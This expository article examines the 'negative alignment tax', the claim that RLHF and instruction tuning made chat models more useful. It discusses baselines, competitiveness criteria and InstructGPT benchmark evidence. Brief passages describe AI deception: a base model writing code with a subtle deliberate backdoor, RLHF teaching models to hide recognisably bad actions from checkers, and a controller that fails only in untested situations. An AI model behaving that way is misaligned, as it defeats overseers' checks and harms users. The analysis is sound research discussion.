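# Negative alignment tax: when safety training makes AI models more useful, and what that does to competitiveness as a test of alignment methods

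## What an alignment tax is and why alignment proposals are tested for competitiveness

An alignment tax is the extra resources or time an aligned AI system takes, or the performance it loses, compared with some stated alternative. The resources may be money, computing power or researchers' time. "Aligned" means, roughly, that the system is trying to do what the people who use it want. Some writers call the tax a safety tax. It is negative when the aligned system performs better than the alternative or takes fewer resources or less time. Several researchers have claimed that the training methods behind today's chat assistants have a negative tax.

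The claim bears on how researchers judge alignment proposals. Many of them expected safe designs to cost more than less safe ones, and so to lose to them. They therefore asked whether each proposal would work and whether a developer with rivals could afford it. Most of the methods that people now claim have a negative tax are ordinary stages in making a chat model, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what each stage does.

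### How developers make a chat model

Developers begin with a base model, a large neural network trained only to predict text. During training, the network receives a passage from a web page or a book and assigns probabilities to what might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the true continuation more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it uses that knowledge to continue documents, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with four more questions in the style of an exam paper. Users worked around this by placing a few worked examples before the request, a technique called few-shot prompting. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike explains that such models are hard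 to handle because they are not trying to help.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this. Leike lists the steps for the early assistants, including ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The developer collects prompts and demonstrations, fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations, collects comparisons, trains a reward model, runs reinforcement learning and has people evaluate the result.

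For instruction tuning, people write demonstrations, which are good responses to a set of prompts. The developer then continues training the model on these prompt-response pairs, using the same prediction task as before. The model learns to predict that a helpful reply will follow a request.

Writing ideal answers is slow, and judging answers is usually easier than writing them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Human labellers look at two or more responses that the model wrote to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model or preference model, which gives every response a score r. In the usual formulation the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is

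1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and training adjusts the scores until the labellers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of three points means about 95%. Next, the chat model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its instruction-tuned version, because without one it tends to end up producing odd text that scores well and reads badly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had set out the two-step plan in general form, as a research direction for alignment: learn a reward function from interaction with the user, then optimise it with reinforcement learning.

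Safety training uses the same methods with different data. For example, when a prompt requests help with a weapon, the demonstration is a refusal and the comparisons favour the response that avoids harm. In practice, developers mix this data into the other training stages, and leaving it out produces a helpful-only model. Developers have since added further stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but most arguments about the alignment tax concern the parts above. People call all of them "alignment", although instruction tuning gives most users something they want, while safety training withholds something that some users want.

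### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than chat assistants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced system takes longer because it requires extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest ways of doing things. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. He proposed that, in the ordinary case, the careful project needs at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the time taken by steps that have to follow one another, so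 hiring more people does little to shorten it.

He argued from comparisons with other engineering. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, and NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. A careful AI project would likewise build in monitoring, test for longer, and sometimes forgo a quick solution that a careless project could use. He thought this would hold even if alignment turned out to be easy in theory. His argument uses no evidence from AI systems, which offered little to measure in 2017. It also compares a careful superintelligence project only with a reckless one, so an aligned chatbot could still be better than the text predictor its developers made it from.

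Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to *Current work in AI alignment*, a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he called the tax the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment". He counted lost competence as well as the time Yudkowsky had counted, and most later writers followed him.

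He also separated two ways of dealing with the tax. People can pay it, as when a company decides to bear the expense, or when companies and governments agree that everybody will. Researchers can also reduce it, either by improving easily aligned kinds of algorithm until they match the rest, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. People had in mind a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a tax so high that aligning a system destroys all its value. A negative tax falls below that range.

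### Why an unaffordable safe design protects nobody

Suppose, as Leike does, that several companies have equally capable base models. One company aligns its model more thoroughly, and the model gets worse at some task. Customers who care about that task then have a reason to switch to a competitor. Switching is easy for businesses that use a model through an API, and Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the long run. The company loses customers, and less aligned models do more of the world's work. In a 2022 passage quoted by Wiktionary, the InstructGPT researchers said they wanted an alignment procedure without a tax because a tax encourages people to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

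A car maker whose safer brakes make its cars more expensive still protects the few people who buy them. But much alignment research is motivated by the worry that an uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe for everyone. A safe design that loses the market would protect nobody from that, including its own developers. One developer cannot solve this problem alone. Either all developers accept the alignment tax, through regulation or agreement, or someone makes the tax small enough for the safe design to compete. Agreements get harder to reach as the tax rises.

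Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and was less widely adopted. He grants that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. One large difference was that anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it at home. The example therefore illustrates how restrictions could reduce adoption, but doesn't establish how strong the effect is. Leike also argues that even a monopolist earns less from a worse model, hesitates over high development costs, and loses sales during any delay if customers would have paid for the unaligned version.

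The argument holds only if nobody enforces alignment standards on all developers. It is also weaker when the AI system does not have to compete in a market. Leike's example is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research needed to align their successors. If this work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 11%, which a developer could well pay. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable, depending on the numbers. Delay would still matter, because people would have to slow or pause AI progress if alignment work fell behind capabilities.

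Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* goes further and leaves competitiveness out of its definition. People can solve the problem, as he defines it, without achieving "fully competitive safety", the ability to scale up AI safely in competition with extremely incautious actors, and they may give up some of AI's benefits to stay safe. Whether this standard is reasonable depends largely on how much one trusts governments and companies to restrain the incautious actors. Those who expect little restraint have to require more of the technical method.

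### Hubinger's four criteria

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared eleven proposals on four criteria, including competitiveness. He calls all four necessary for any account of how to build safe advanced AI with current machine learning, so a proposal that fails one cannot make up for it by doing well on the others.

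Outer alignment is the question of whether developers would like a model that really was trying to optimise the objective they train for. Inner alignment is the question of how training can guarantee that the model is trying to accomplish that objective. In RLHF, the objective is a high score from the reward model. If labellers prefer flattery, flattery scores well, and outer alignment fails. Inner alignment fails if the model has picked up some other goal that happened to earn high scores during training. Hubinger gives a simpler example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. Developers train a model to get to the end of mazes, and it succeeds. They know only that it got there in the training mazes, and a model with a different goal could do the same but go somewhere else in a new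 maze.

Hubinger called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and divided it into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing all of that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system, if the proposal works, would satisfy the use cases for advanced AI, such as filling the economic niches that people want AGI to fill. A proposal can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a system that only answers questions might be cheap to train but unable to do much of the work people wanted AGI for.

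These thresholds are more lenient than the word "competitive" suggests. A team that starts a year ahead and uses four months of its lead for alignment has incurred an alignment tax but is still training-competitive. Performance competitiveness, as Hubinger words it, depends on how well the system serves the uses people have for it, and does not require it to beat every rival. A method can therefore pass the competitiveness test with a positive alignment tax.

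Hubinger's reason for requiring competitiveness is clearest in his discussion of the proposal to do nothing. Doing nothing has no chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final), so it is perfect if judged on safety alone. Hubinger calls it just as unacceptable as an unsafe proposal, because other people would go on building advanced AI and the risk would stay the same. He wants a proposal that substantially lowers the risk for the world, and he names several ways a safe system could do so. It could show other developers how to build safe AI, be powerful enough to help with further alignment research, or give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can contest it, which they then use to reduce the danger. As he puts it in the Future of Life Institute interview, the AI has to actually do something. Commercial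 success matters to this argument only so far as it helps a safe system have one of these effects.

### Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness and Leike's three taxes

Two months before Hubinger's paper, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), a post for the research group AI Impacts, divided the notion differently. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems do, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate than they do, and date-competitive to the extent that its developers can create it sooner than rival developers can create theirs, or not much later.

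Whether capability, price or timing matters most depends on the contest. Kokotajlo sketches a scenario in which the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so fast that its owners gain control of the future. There, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days late. In another scenario, billions of AI agents gradually come to dominate the economy over several decades, so a delay hardly matters, and price and quality decide which designs spread. In his last scenario, a few powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and they need the best AI advisers, whatever the price. A safety method can do well in one scenario and badly in another. For example, a method that makes AI systems avoid large effects on the world might do well in the gradual economy but be useless for advising world leaders, whose advisers have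 to have an impact. Kokotajlo offers these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and calls his verdicts on particular methods "mere hot takes". They do show that a claim that a method is competitive should specify the contest, much as a claim about an alignment tax should specify the alternative it is measured against.

Leike describes three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs than the base model on some capability. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

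He suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power the aligned model needs when answering to get from Z′ back to Z. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%. His next example does not quite fit this definition. He gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, but three extra answers on 10% of tasks add only 30%. The tax is 40% only if the model writes the four answers in addition to a first attempt. The measure is still useful because it converts a drop in benchmark score into a monetary cost.

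He guesses that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The pipeline took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse code and data. He warns against assuming that improvement will continue, because more capable models will do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers will then need new techniques, such as AI assistance for the people who judge the answers.

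The table compares the three vocabularies. Two of them have separate names for calendar time and money, while Hubinger's term "training competitiveness" covers both.

| What is at stake | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well the finished system works | Performance competitiveness | Performance-competitiveness | Performance tax |
| Money, labour and computing power to build it | Training competitiveness | Cost-competitiveness | Development tax |
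| Cost of running it | No separate term | Cost-competitiveness | Performance tax, when measured as extra computing power |
| Calendar time until it is ready | Training competitiveness | Date-competitiveness | Time-to-deployment tax |

Outer and inner alignment have no counterpart in the other two columns because Kokotajlo and Leike classify a method's competitive disadvantages and leave open whether it works.

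These terms were useful because people expected safety to have a downside, but Leike's essay already includes evidence against that expectation. For most uses, he writes, the tax on a model's usability had been "quite significantly negative" compared with base models. Most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. On prompts from OpenAI's own test site, human evaluators on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may carry a tax of their own. InstructGPT also took months and money to make, so two of his three taxes were still positive. But customers preferred the result, which is reason enough for a company that wants customers to use the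 method. If the best-known alignment methods all make models more appealing in this way, a test meant to rule out uncompetitive methods may have few to reject. Alternatively, customers may have liked something about InstructGPT other than the kind of safety whose tax Yudkowsky had tried to estimate.

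## Negative compared with what: the choice of baseline

Leike called the tax on InstructGPT's usability negative because he compared the model with base models. Against a different alternative, the same model could have had a positive tax. To see how much depends on the choice, let U(x) stand for the usefulness of a system x, meaning what users get from it as they normally use it. The tax on an aligned system a, measured against a baseline b, is

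tax = U(b) − U(a)

provided that a and b have the same budget.

The aligned model and the baseline need equal budgets because money spent on alignment could have been spent on something else. Suppose a company spends a million dollars on an alignment method and its model becomes five points more useful. If the same million spent on better training data would have added eight points, the method has a tax of three points, even though the model improved. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, describes a formal model of this trade-off developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. Competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how they fare against rivals. The formal model assumes a positive tax, since every dollar spent on safety comes out of performance, so it can't be evidence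 that the tax is positive.

### Four baselines

Claims of a negative tax usually compare a chat model with the base model it was trained from. In *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, beren (2023) argues that instruction tuning and RLHF massively narrow the range of text a model can produce but make a much larger share of it useful. Base models, beren writes, were "pretty much useless in practice" for most economic tasks, and the constraints created the economic value. This comparison shows whether users benefit from post-training as a whole, but not which parts of it help them.

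Comparing the released model with a helpful-only model isolates the effect of safety training.

The best unaligned system is the most useful system a developer could build with the same budget if it didn't care about alignment. The previous section's argument about competition depends on this baseline, because a rival who ignores safety will build the most useful system it can and has no reason to stop at a base model. Nobody can measure this baseline directly, because that would require testing systems that nobody has built.

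The last baseline is the best system of any kind that the budget allows, aligned or not.

The table uses invented numbers to compare one released model, with a usefulness of 72, against all four baselines. The best unaligned system scores slightly higher than the helpful-only model because its developer skips safety training and spends the money on something users want.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Usefulness of the baseline | Tax on the released model |
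| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | The effect of all post-training | 40 | −32 |
| Helpful-only model | The effect of training to avoid harm | 75 | +3 |
| Best unaligned system | The disadvantage against a rival who ignores alignment | 77 | +5 |
| Best system of any kind | The distance from the most useful system possible | 77 | +5 |

Two researchers could agree on every fact about a model and still report alignment taxes of −32 and +3 points, because they chose different baselines. Suppose training the model to help raises its score by 35 points and training it to avoid harm lowers it by 3. The tax is −32 relative to the model before post-training, and +3 relative to a model trained only to help. The first figure matters to a company deciding whether to do any post-training. But companies that sell chat assistants decided to do it long ago, and a rival might still be tempted to drop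 the harm-avoidance training to gain 3 points.

The comparison with the helpful-only model also depends on what "aligned" means. If it means only that a system tries to do what its user wants, the helpful-only model could be called aligned. Under that definition, the three points are lost to protecting other people from the user, and whether to call that loss an alignment tax is a matter of terminology. The example uses the common definition, which includes harm avoidance.

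### Why one of these taxes can't be negative

Take all the systems a developer could build within a given budget. Let A be the usefulness of the best aligned one, and N the usefulness of the best one that is not aligned. The best system of any kind is whichever of these two is more useful, so the tax on the best aligned system is

max(A, N) − A

When the baseline is the best system of any kind, aligned or not, the alignment tax can't be negative, because the best aligned system is one of the systems being compared. Any other aligned system does no better than the best aligned one, so its tax is at least as high. This argument relies only on the definition of the tax and uses no facts about AI.

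If the baseline is the best unaligned system, the tax is N − A, which is negative whenever the best aligned system is more useful. Using the best system of any kind as the baseline gives the same figure when N is larger than A. When the aligned system is more useful, however, that baseline gives a tax of zero, so only the first baseline measures how far ahead the aligned system is.

The tax can be negative against the best unaligned system only if developers cannot get the part of a method that makes a model useful without the part that aligns it. If a developer can use the useful part alone, without extra resources, they can build an unaligned system at least as useful as the aligned one. N is then at least as large as A, and the tax isn't negative. The chat model in the table fails this condition, since leaving out the harm-avoidance data raises its score from 72 to 75.

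Some machines come closer to meeting it. A comment on the version of *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* posted to the online forum LessWrong gives the example of self-driving cars and robots, which have essentially no economic value if they are so unreliable that they cause more damage than gain.

A delivery robot is another example, again with invented numbers. With a careless controller, it makes 100 deliveries a day, each worth $5 to its owner, and causes $600 of damage, so the owner loses $100 a day. With a careful controller, it makes 80 deliveries a day and causes $20 of damage, so the owner earns $380 a day. The tax on the careful controller is therefore −$480 a day. A developer can't remove the carefulness and keep the earnings, because the earnings depend on avoiding the damage.

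This assumes that the owner pays for the damage. If strangers bear the cost and can't claim compensation, the owner gets $500 a day from the careless robot and $400 from the careful one, so the tax becomes +$100 a day. Liability law could therefore change the sign of an alignment tax even if the software stays the same.

A harder problem remains even when the owner pays for everything. A controller might drive carefully except in one rare situation that nobody has tested. It isn't aligned, but on an ordinary day it earns the same $380 as the careful one, so the tax measured against it is about zero until that situation arises. Hubinger's maze example has the same structure. Usefulness and alignment are inseparable only for misbehaviour that users notice and pay for. The failures that alignment researchers fear most would stay hidden during ordinary use, so a measure of ordinary usefulness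 doesn't include the benefit of preventing them.

### The 2024 argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, gives the fullest general argument that alignment can have a negative tax. Its authors include Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, which does client work and alignment research. A survey of alignment researchers had prompted them to reconsider how alignment relates to capabilities.

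They start from the expectation that safe advanced AI will carry a significant alignment tax compared with an equally capable unaligned system. The forum's wiki describes no tax as the best case, but they propose a better one, in which a system becomes more competent "by virtue of its alignment properties".

Their next premise is that this has already happened, if only weakly. They write that OpenAI's GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned than its base model, as are virtually all frontier models compared with theirs. RLHF makes a model's outputs less toxic and dangerous, and the leading developers all adopted it, probably because they needed it to compete rather than out of concern about existential risk. The post also cites results from Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The authors call these examples a basic proof of concept, and they expect that better ones exist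 and that RLHF probably won't scale to much more capable systems.

The authors think companies have such strong financial incentives to build more powerful AI that any realistic plan must end in highly capable systems while also avoiding existential risk. A company indifferent to safety has no reason to use an alignment method unless it improves capability, so the authors prefer negative-tax methods to methods with no tax. In the extreme case, they imagine a technique that is guaranteed to eliminate existential risk and improves capabilities so clearly that anyone trying to build AGI has to use it.

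They conclude that researchers and founders of alignment startups should look for neglected methods of this kind. They favour what they call prosocial algorithms, such as theory of mind, empathy and "self-other overlap", which would build the interests of others into a system's goals. They suspect that human brains already run something similar and that an AI with the right version would by default not want to kill everyone. The post gives no experimental results for these ideas and calls the notion of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic". It also warns against developers who present capability gains as safety work, and advises against pushing ahead with capabilities while robust negative-tax methods don't exist.

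The premise about incentives is reasonable, but the premise about existing examples depends on a change of baseline. The wiki's definition refers to an unaligned alternative, and the post's thesis is about how alignment properties affect competence. GPT-4's base model lacks harm avoidance, but it also lacks instruction following, a conversational manner and everything else added in post-training. Comparing it with the post-trained model therefore can't show that alignment properties caused the gain. A comparison with a helpful-only GPT-4 would be a better test, but the post doesn't include one.

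The premise about incentives also requires a method's capability gain to be inseparable from its safety benefit. A company that can adopt only the useful part of a method will do so if the rest has any drawback for the company, and the method will then spread without its safety benefit. The imagined technique avoids this because a company can't get the capability without the safety. RLHF doesn't obviously have that property, as the first objection in the comments shows.

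### Objections and replies

One commenter under *The case for a negative alignment tax* thought that zero was probably the right minimum for the tax. The commenter had proposed having AI agents think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can script this step to consider efficacy and cost, ethical consequences, or both. The method may well improve an agent's capabilities, but adding the ethical check takes slightly longer than checking efficacy and cost alone, so the alignment part has a small positive tax.

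The commenter treated RLHF the same way. RLHF raises both alignment and human-judged performance when labellers reward both. The commenter doubted that the model's capabilities would suffer if a developer told labellers to reward only helpfulness, and thought they would probably improve. This is the floor argument applied to a real method, with the helpful-only model as the alternative. The commenter did allow that the helpful-only model would take a little more work to develop, because labellers who get no particular instructions will probably reward ethical behaviour and helpfulness together, and the developer would have to separate them.

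Rosenblatt replied by distinguishing two kinds of method. The first can serve alignment or capabilities, depending on how a developer implements it. He put the commenter's agent in this group and agreed that such methods don't inherently have a negative tax. The second inherently improves both alignment and capabilities. He had in mind a technique invented for safety reasons that proves so useful that even "greedy capitalists" must adopt it to remain competitive, and he called RLHF probably the best concrete example. He thought it a stretch to count refusals as lost capability when RLHF accounts for so much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model.

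The distinction is sound, and it matches the condition for a negative tax against the best unaligned system. But RLHF belongs in the first group. The algorithm rewards whatever the labellers prefer, and another commenter pointed out that a developer could use it to train a spambot by having people rate how human its messages look and how much the messages make them want to buy something. Every major developer uses RLHF, which shows that they can't do without training on human preferences, but not that those preferences have to favour harmless answers. In the exchange over refusals, the commenter's baseline was a helpful-only model, while Rosenblatt went back to the base model.

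Another comment applied the floor argument to advanced agents. An agent pursuing goal A will be less capable of achieving it if it must also serve goal B. This is likewise true by construction, because a second goal can only rule out some of the ways to pursue the first. Rosenblatt answered that a developer should build the agent so that other people's interests are part of its own goals, and he suspected that important social skills may depend on having such goals. The first half of his answer changes the agent's goals but doesn't answer the point about how well an agent can pursue A alone. The second half is an empirical conjecture that could make the tax negative. If agents can't learn to cooperate well without caring about others, a rival can't build an equally cooperative unaligned agent. Human con artists are some evidence against the conjecture, since they can be charming and perceptive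 without caring much about their victims.

One commenter questioned whether the comparison with a base model measures usefulness and alignment separately: "An AI that is just ignoring all your instructions is neither useful nor aligned." If following instructions counts towards both scores, any method that teaches it will raise both, and the result is weak evidence about whether safety conflicts with performance. In the commenter's example of a real alignment tax, GPT-4's base model would be reluctant to work, but with the right prompt and some luck it would show great competence. Its code might look professional and contain a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while the model trained with RLHF would reliably write novice-looking code without one.

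Whether the tax is negative can depend on whether it measures usefulness or capability. Suppose the invented base model from the table scores 40 in ordinary use, but an expert with carefully written prompts can get 74 out of it, while the released model scores 72 regardless of the prompt. The tax on usefulness is −32 and the tax on capability is +2. Most customers would care only about the first figure. The second matters more to someone worried about what a determined person could do with the base model, or about whether post-training removed abilities.

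The strongest criticism about definitions came from a commenter who distinguished three quantities that people call an alignment tax. The first two concern transformative AI, AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The first is how much harder it is to build the technologically closest friendly transformative AI than the closest dangerous one. The second is the expected difficulty of building transformative AI given that it is friendly, minus the expected difficulty of building it whether friendly or dangerous. The third is the average amount by which effort spent on alignment reduces the broader capability or usefulness of AI. The third can be negative while the first two are positive, and the commenter thought it much too hasty to call that situation optimistic.

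Suppose, for example, that the closest dangerous system is ten years away and the closest friendly one fourteen. Alignment researchers then discover a training method that makes today's models more useful but also speeds up work on advanced ones, so that the dangerous system is eight years away and the friendly one eleven. The method makes models more useful on average, but the friendly system still takes three years longer than the dangerous one, which now arrives two years earlier than before. Yudkowsky originally estimated this gap between a careful project and a reckless one, so evidence that chat assistants are better than base models is barely relevant to it.

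*The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts that improving capabilities through alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It says it isn't celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. It calls for methods strong enough that people trying to build the most capable AI would switch to them from methods that offer similar gains without the alignment. The aim is coherent, but in stating it the post concedes that its examples don't show it has been met.

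The authors and one commenter also disagreed about what counts as "aligned". The commenter held that RLHF makes alignment worse because it trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so people checking for such actions will conclude that things are going well. If that is right and the market favours RLHF, the tax is hugely positive. The authors replied that, for current models, the claim seems false compared with a world without RLHF, where a model might tell anybody who asked how to make anthrax. They were judging how models behave now, while the commenter was judging whether AI will end up harming society. Measuring usefulness can't settle this, because they disagree about which systems to count as aligned when calculating the tax.

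### What developers know and what is possible

The floor argument covers every system possible within a given budget, including systems that nobody knows how to build. Developers can only choose among methods they know, and the alignment tax can be negative for a while compared with those alternatives.

In the table's example, suppose developers at first know how to make only the base model, which has a usefulness of 40. Alignment researchers then discover a form of post-training that produces the released model, at 72. The base model is still the best unaligned system anybody knows how to build, so the tax is −32, and even a company with no interest in safety has a reason to adopt the method. The helpful-only model, at 75, was possible within the budget all along. Once somebody works out how to make it, the tax on the released model rises to +3, although the released model hasn't changed.

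The post describes something like this when it says that a good technique can "shift the entire tradeoff curve". The curve shows the greatest usefulness developers know how to achieve at each level of alignment. A discovery can raise the whole curve, so that the new aligned system beats every system on the old one. But the new curve may still slope downwards, in which case a developer can gain a little more usefulness by giving up some alignment. The post acknowledges that such trade-offs would remain.

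The value of a temporary negative tax depends on how long it takes someone to separate the useful part of the method from the rest. With RLHF, this requires little more than different prompts and different instructions to the labellers, so the advantage could not have lasted long. A method that builds concern for others into a system's architecture might be harder to take apart, as its proponents hope. But it would be difficult to prove that nobody could ever do so, because the proof would have to cover unaligned systems that no one has thought of yet. A rival needs to find only one that works, and has a commercial reason to look for it whenever removing the alignment would make the product even slightly better.

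The sign of the tax can also change as systems become more capable. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt lets the tax vary with the capability level of a dangerous technology. His curves can represent a safety problem that people solve once and can then stop investing in, or one that takes a constant share of resources forever. A negative tax on chat assistants covers one range of capability levels on such a curve.

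The alignment tax of limiting how far ahead an AI can plan depends on how far it could plan without the limit. Such a limit would impose almost no tax, beren argued, because nobody today gains from a system that plans billions of years ahead. A commenter under *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* replied that better planning is valuable at every scale from minutes to years, so developers have a reason to keep extending it even if going too far would eventually lose them money. A one-year limit wouldn't affect a model that can't plan beyond an afternoon, but it would make a model that could run a company for a decade considerably less useful.

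## Evidence that RLHF and instruction tuning made models more useful

Most of the evidence for a negative alignment tax comes from experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2021 and 2022. The researchers asked people which responses they preferred and scored models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. They nearly always used a base model as the baseline. The models are now obsolete, but people still use the results as evidence, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* did in 2024.

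### A prompt instead of training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began with a method that needs no training. They put a 4,600-word prompt before the user's text. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and a base model that reads it tends to continue in the same style. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt before the team had any evaluations to tune it to.

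A long prompt takes up space and computing power every time the model runs, so the team also trained its effect into the model. Let p₀(X|C) be the probability the original model gives to a text X after the prompt C. The new model, p_θ, learns to give X the same probability without the prompt, by minimising

D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The researchers called this training method context distillation. They used a toy example to show how it differs from ordinary training on the prompt's text. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model trained on that list as a document doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it will continue the count once someone starts it.

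To look for an alignment tax, Askell and colleagues ran models of several sizes with and without the prompt. They tested models with extra training on Python code on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs. The prompt made small models significantly worse, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, both the prompt and the distilled version lowered accuracy slightly, and the loss didn't depend much on model size. Reformatting the Lambada questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did, so I would not treat the loss as strong evidence of a tax.

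The team also collected about 6,000 human comparisons between models. They left out base models without a prompt, which were too poor as chat assistants to be worth testing because they would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a reply.

### What people preferred

The InstructGPT results that Leike cited appear in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000, and the team then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The team tested the model on prompts from other customers.

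Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85% of the time. Since worked examples help a base model, the team also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, and the team used the best one they found. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Prompts that customers had written for InstructGPT might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

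Labellers also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, although the smaller model was less capable. With worked examples in the prompt, it chose the right continuation of a passage 56% of the time on the HellaSwag benchmark, against 79% for the large GPT-3, and it was well behind on reading comprehension and translation. For everyday requests, people preferred its answers because it attempted what they had asked for.

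The training also took little computing. The final 175B model required 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 required for GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) These figures exclude the contractors' pay and the researchers' time.

A base model is a weak comparison, though, because other researchers were already training models to follow instructions for reasons that had little to do with alignment. FLAN and T0, two datasets from 2021, combine various standard language tasks with written instructions for each. They came from research on generalisation across tasks, which had repeatedly found that training a model on many tasks with instructions improves its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each dataset. The two resulting models did better than plain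 GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, but labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

InstructGPT therefore had a negative tax even compared with instruction tuning that researchers had developed for capability. But the team attributes this to the mix of tasks in the training data, not to safety. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on requests like those in the test, and any company with customers could have collected similar ones.

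### Gains and losses on benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues also measured a positive tax. After RLHF, the 175B model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. To reduce the loss, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning, so that the model π maximised

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first term is the ordinary RLHF objective, which is the reward r for a response y to a prompt x minus a penalty for drifting away from π_SFT, the model trained on demonstrations. The second term rewards the model for giving high probability to text z from the pretraining data, and γ sets its weight. The team used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. A stronger drift penalty couldn't replace the second term. In tests on the 1.3B model, even a β one hundred times the default didn't remove the losses, and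 it reduced the reward considerably.

The table shows the scores of the 175B models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP often requires some arithmetic. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
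| DROP (F1) | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | Few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
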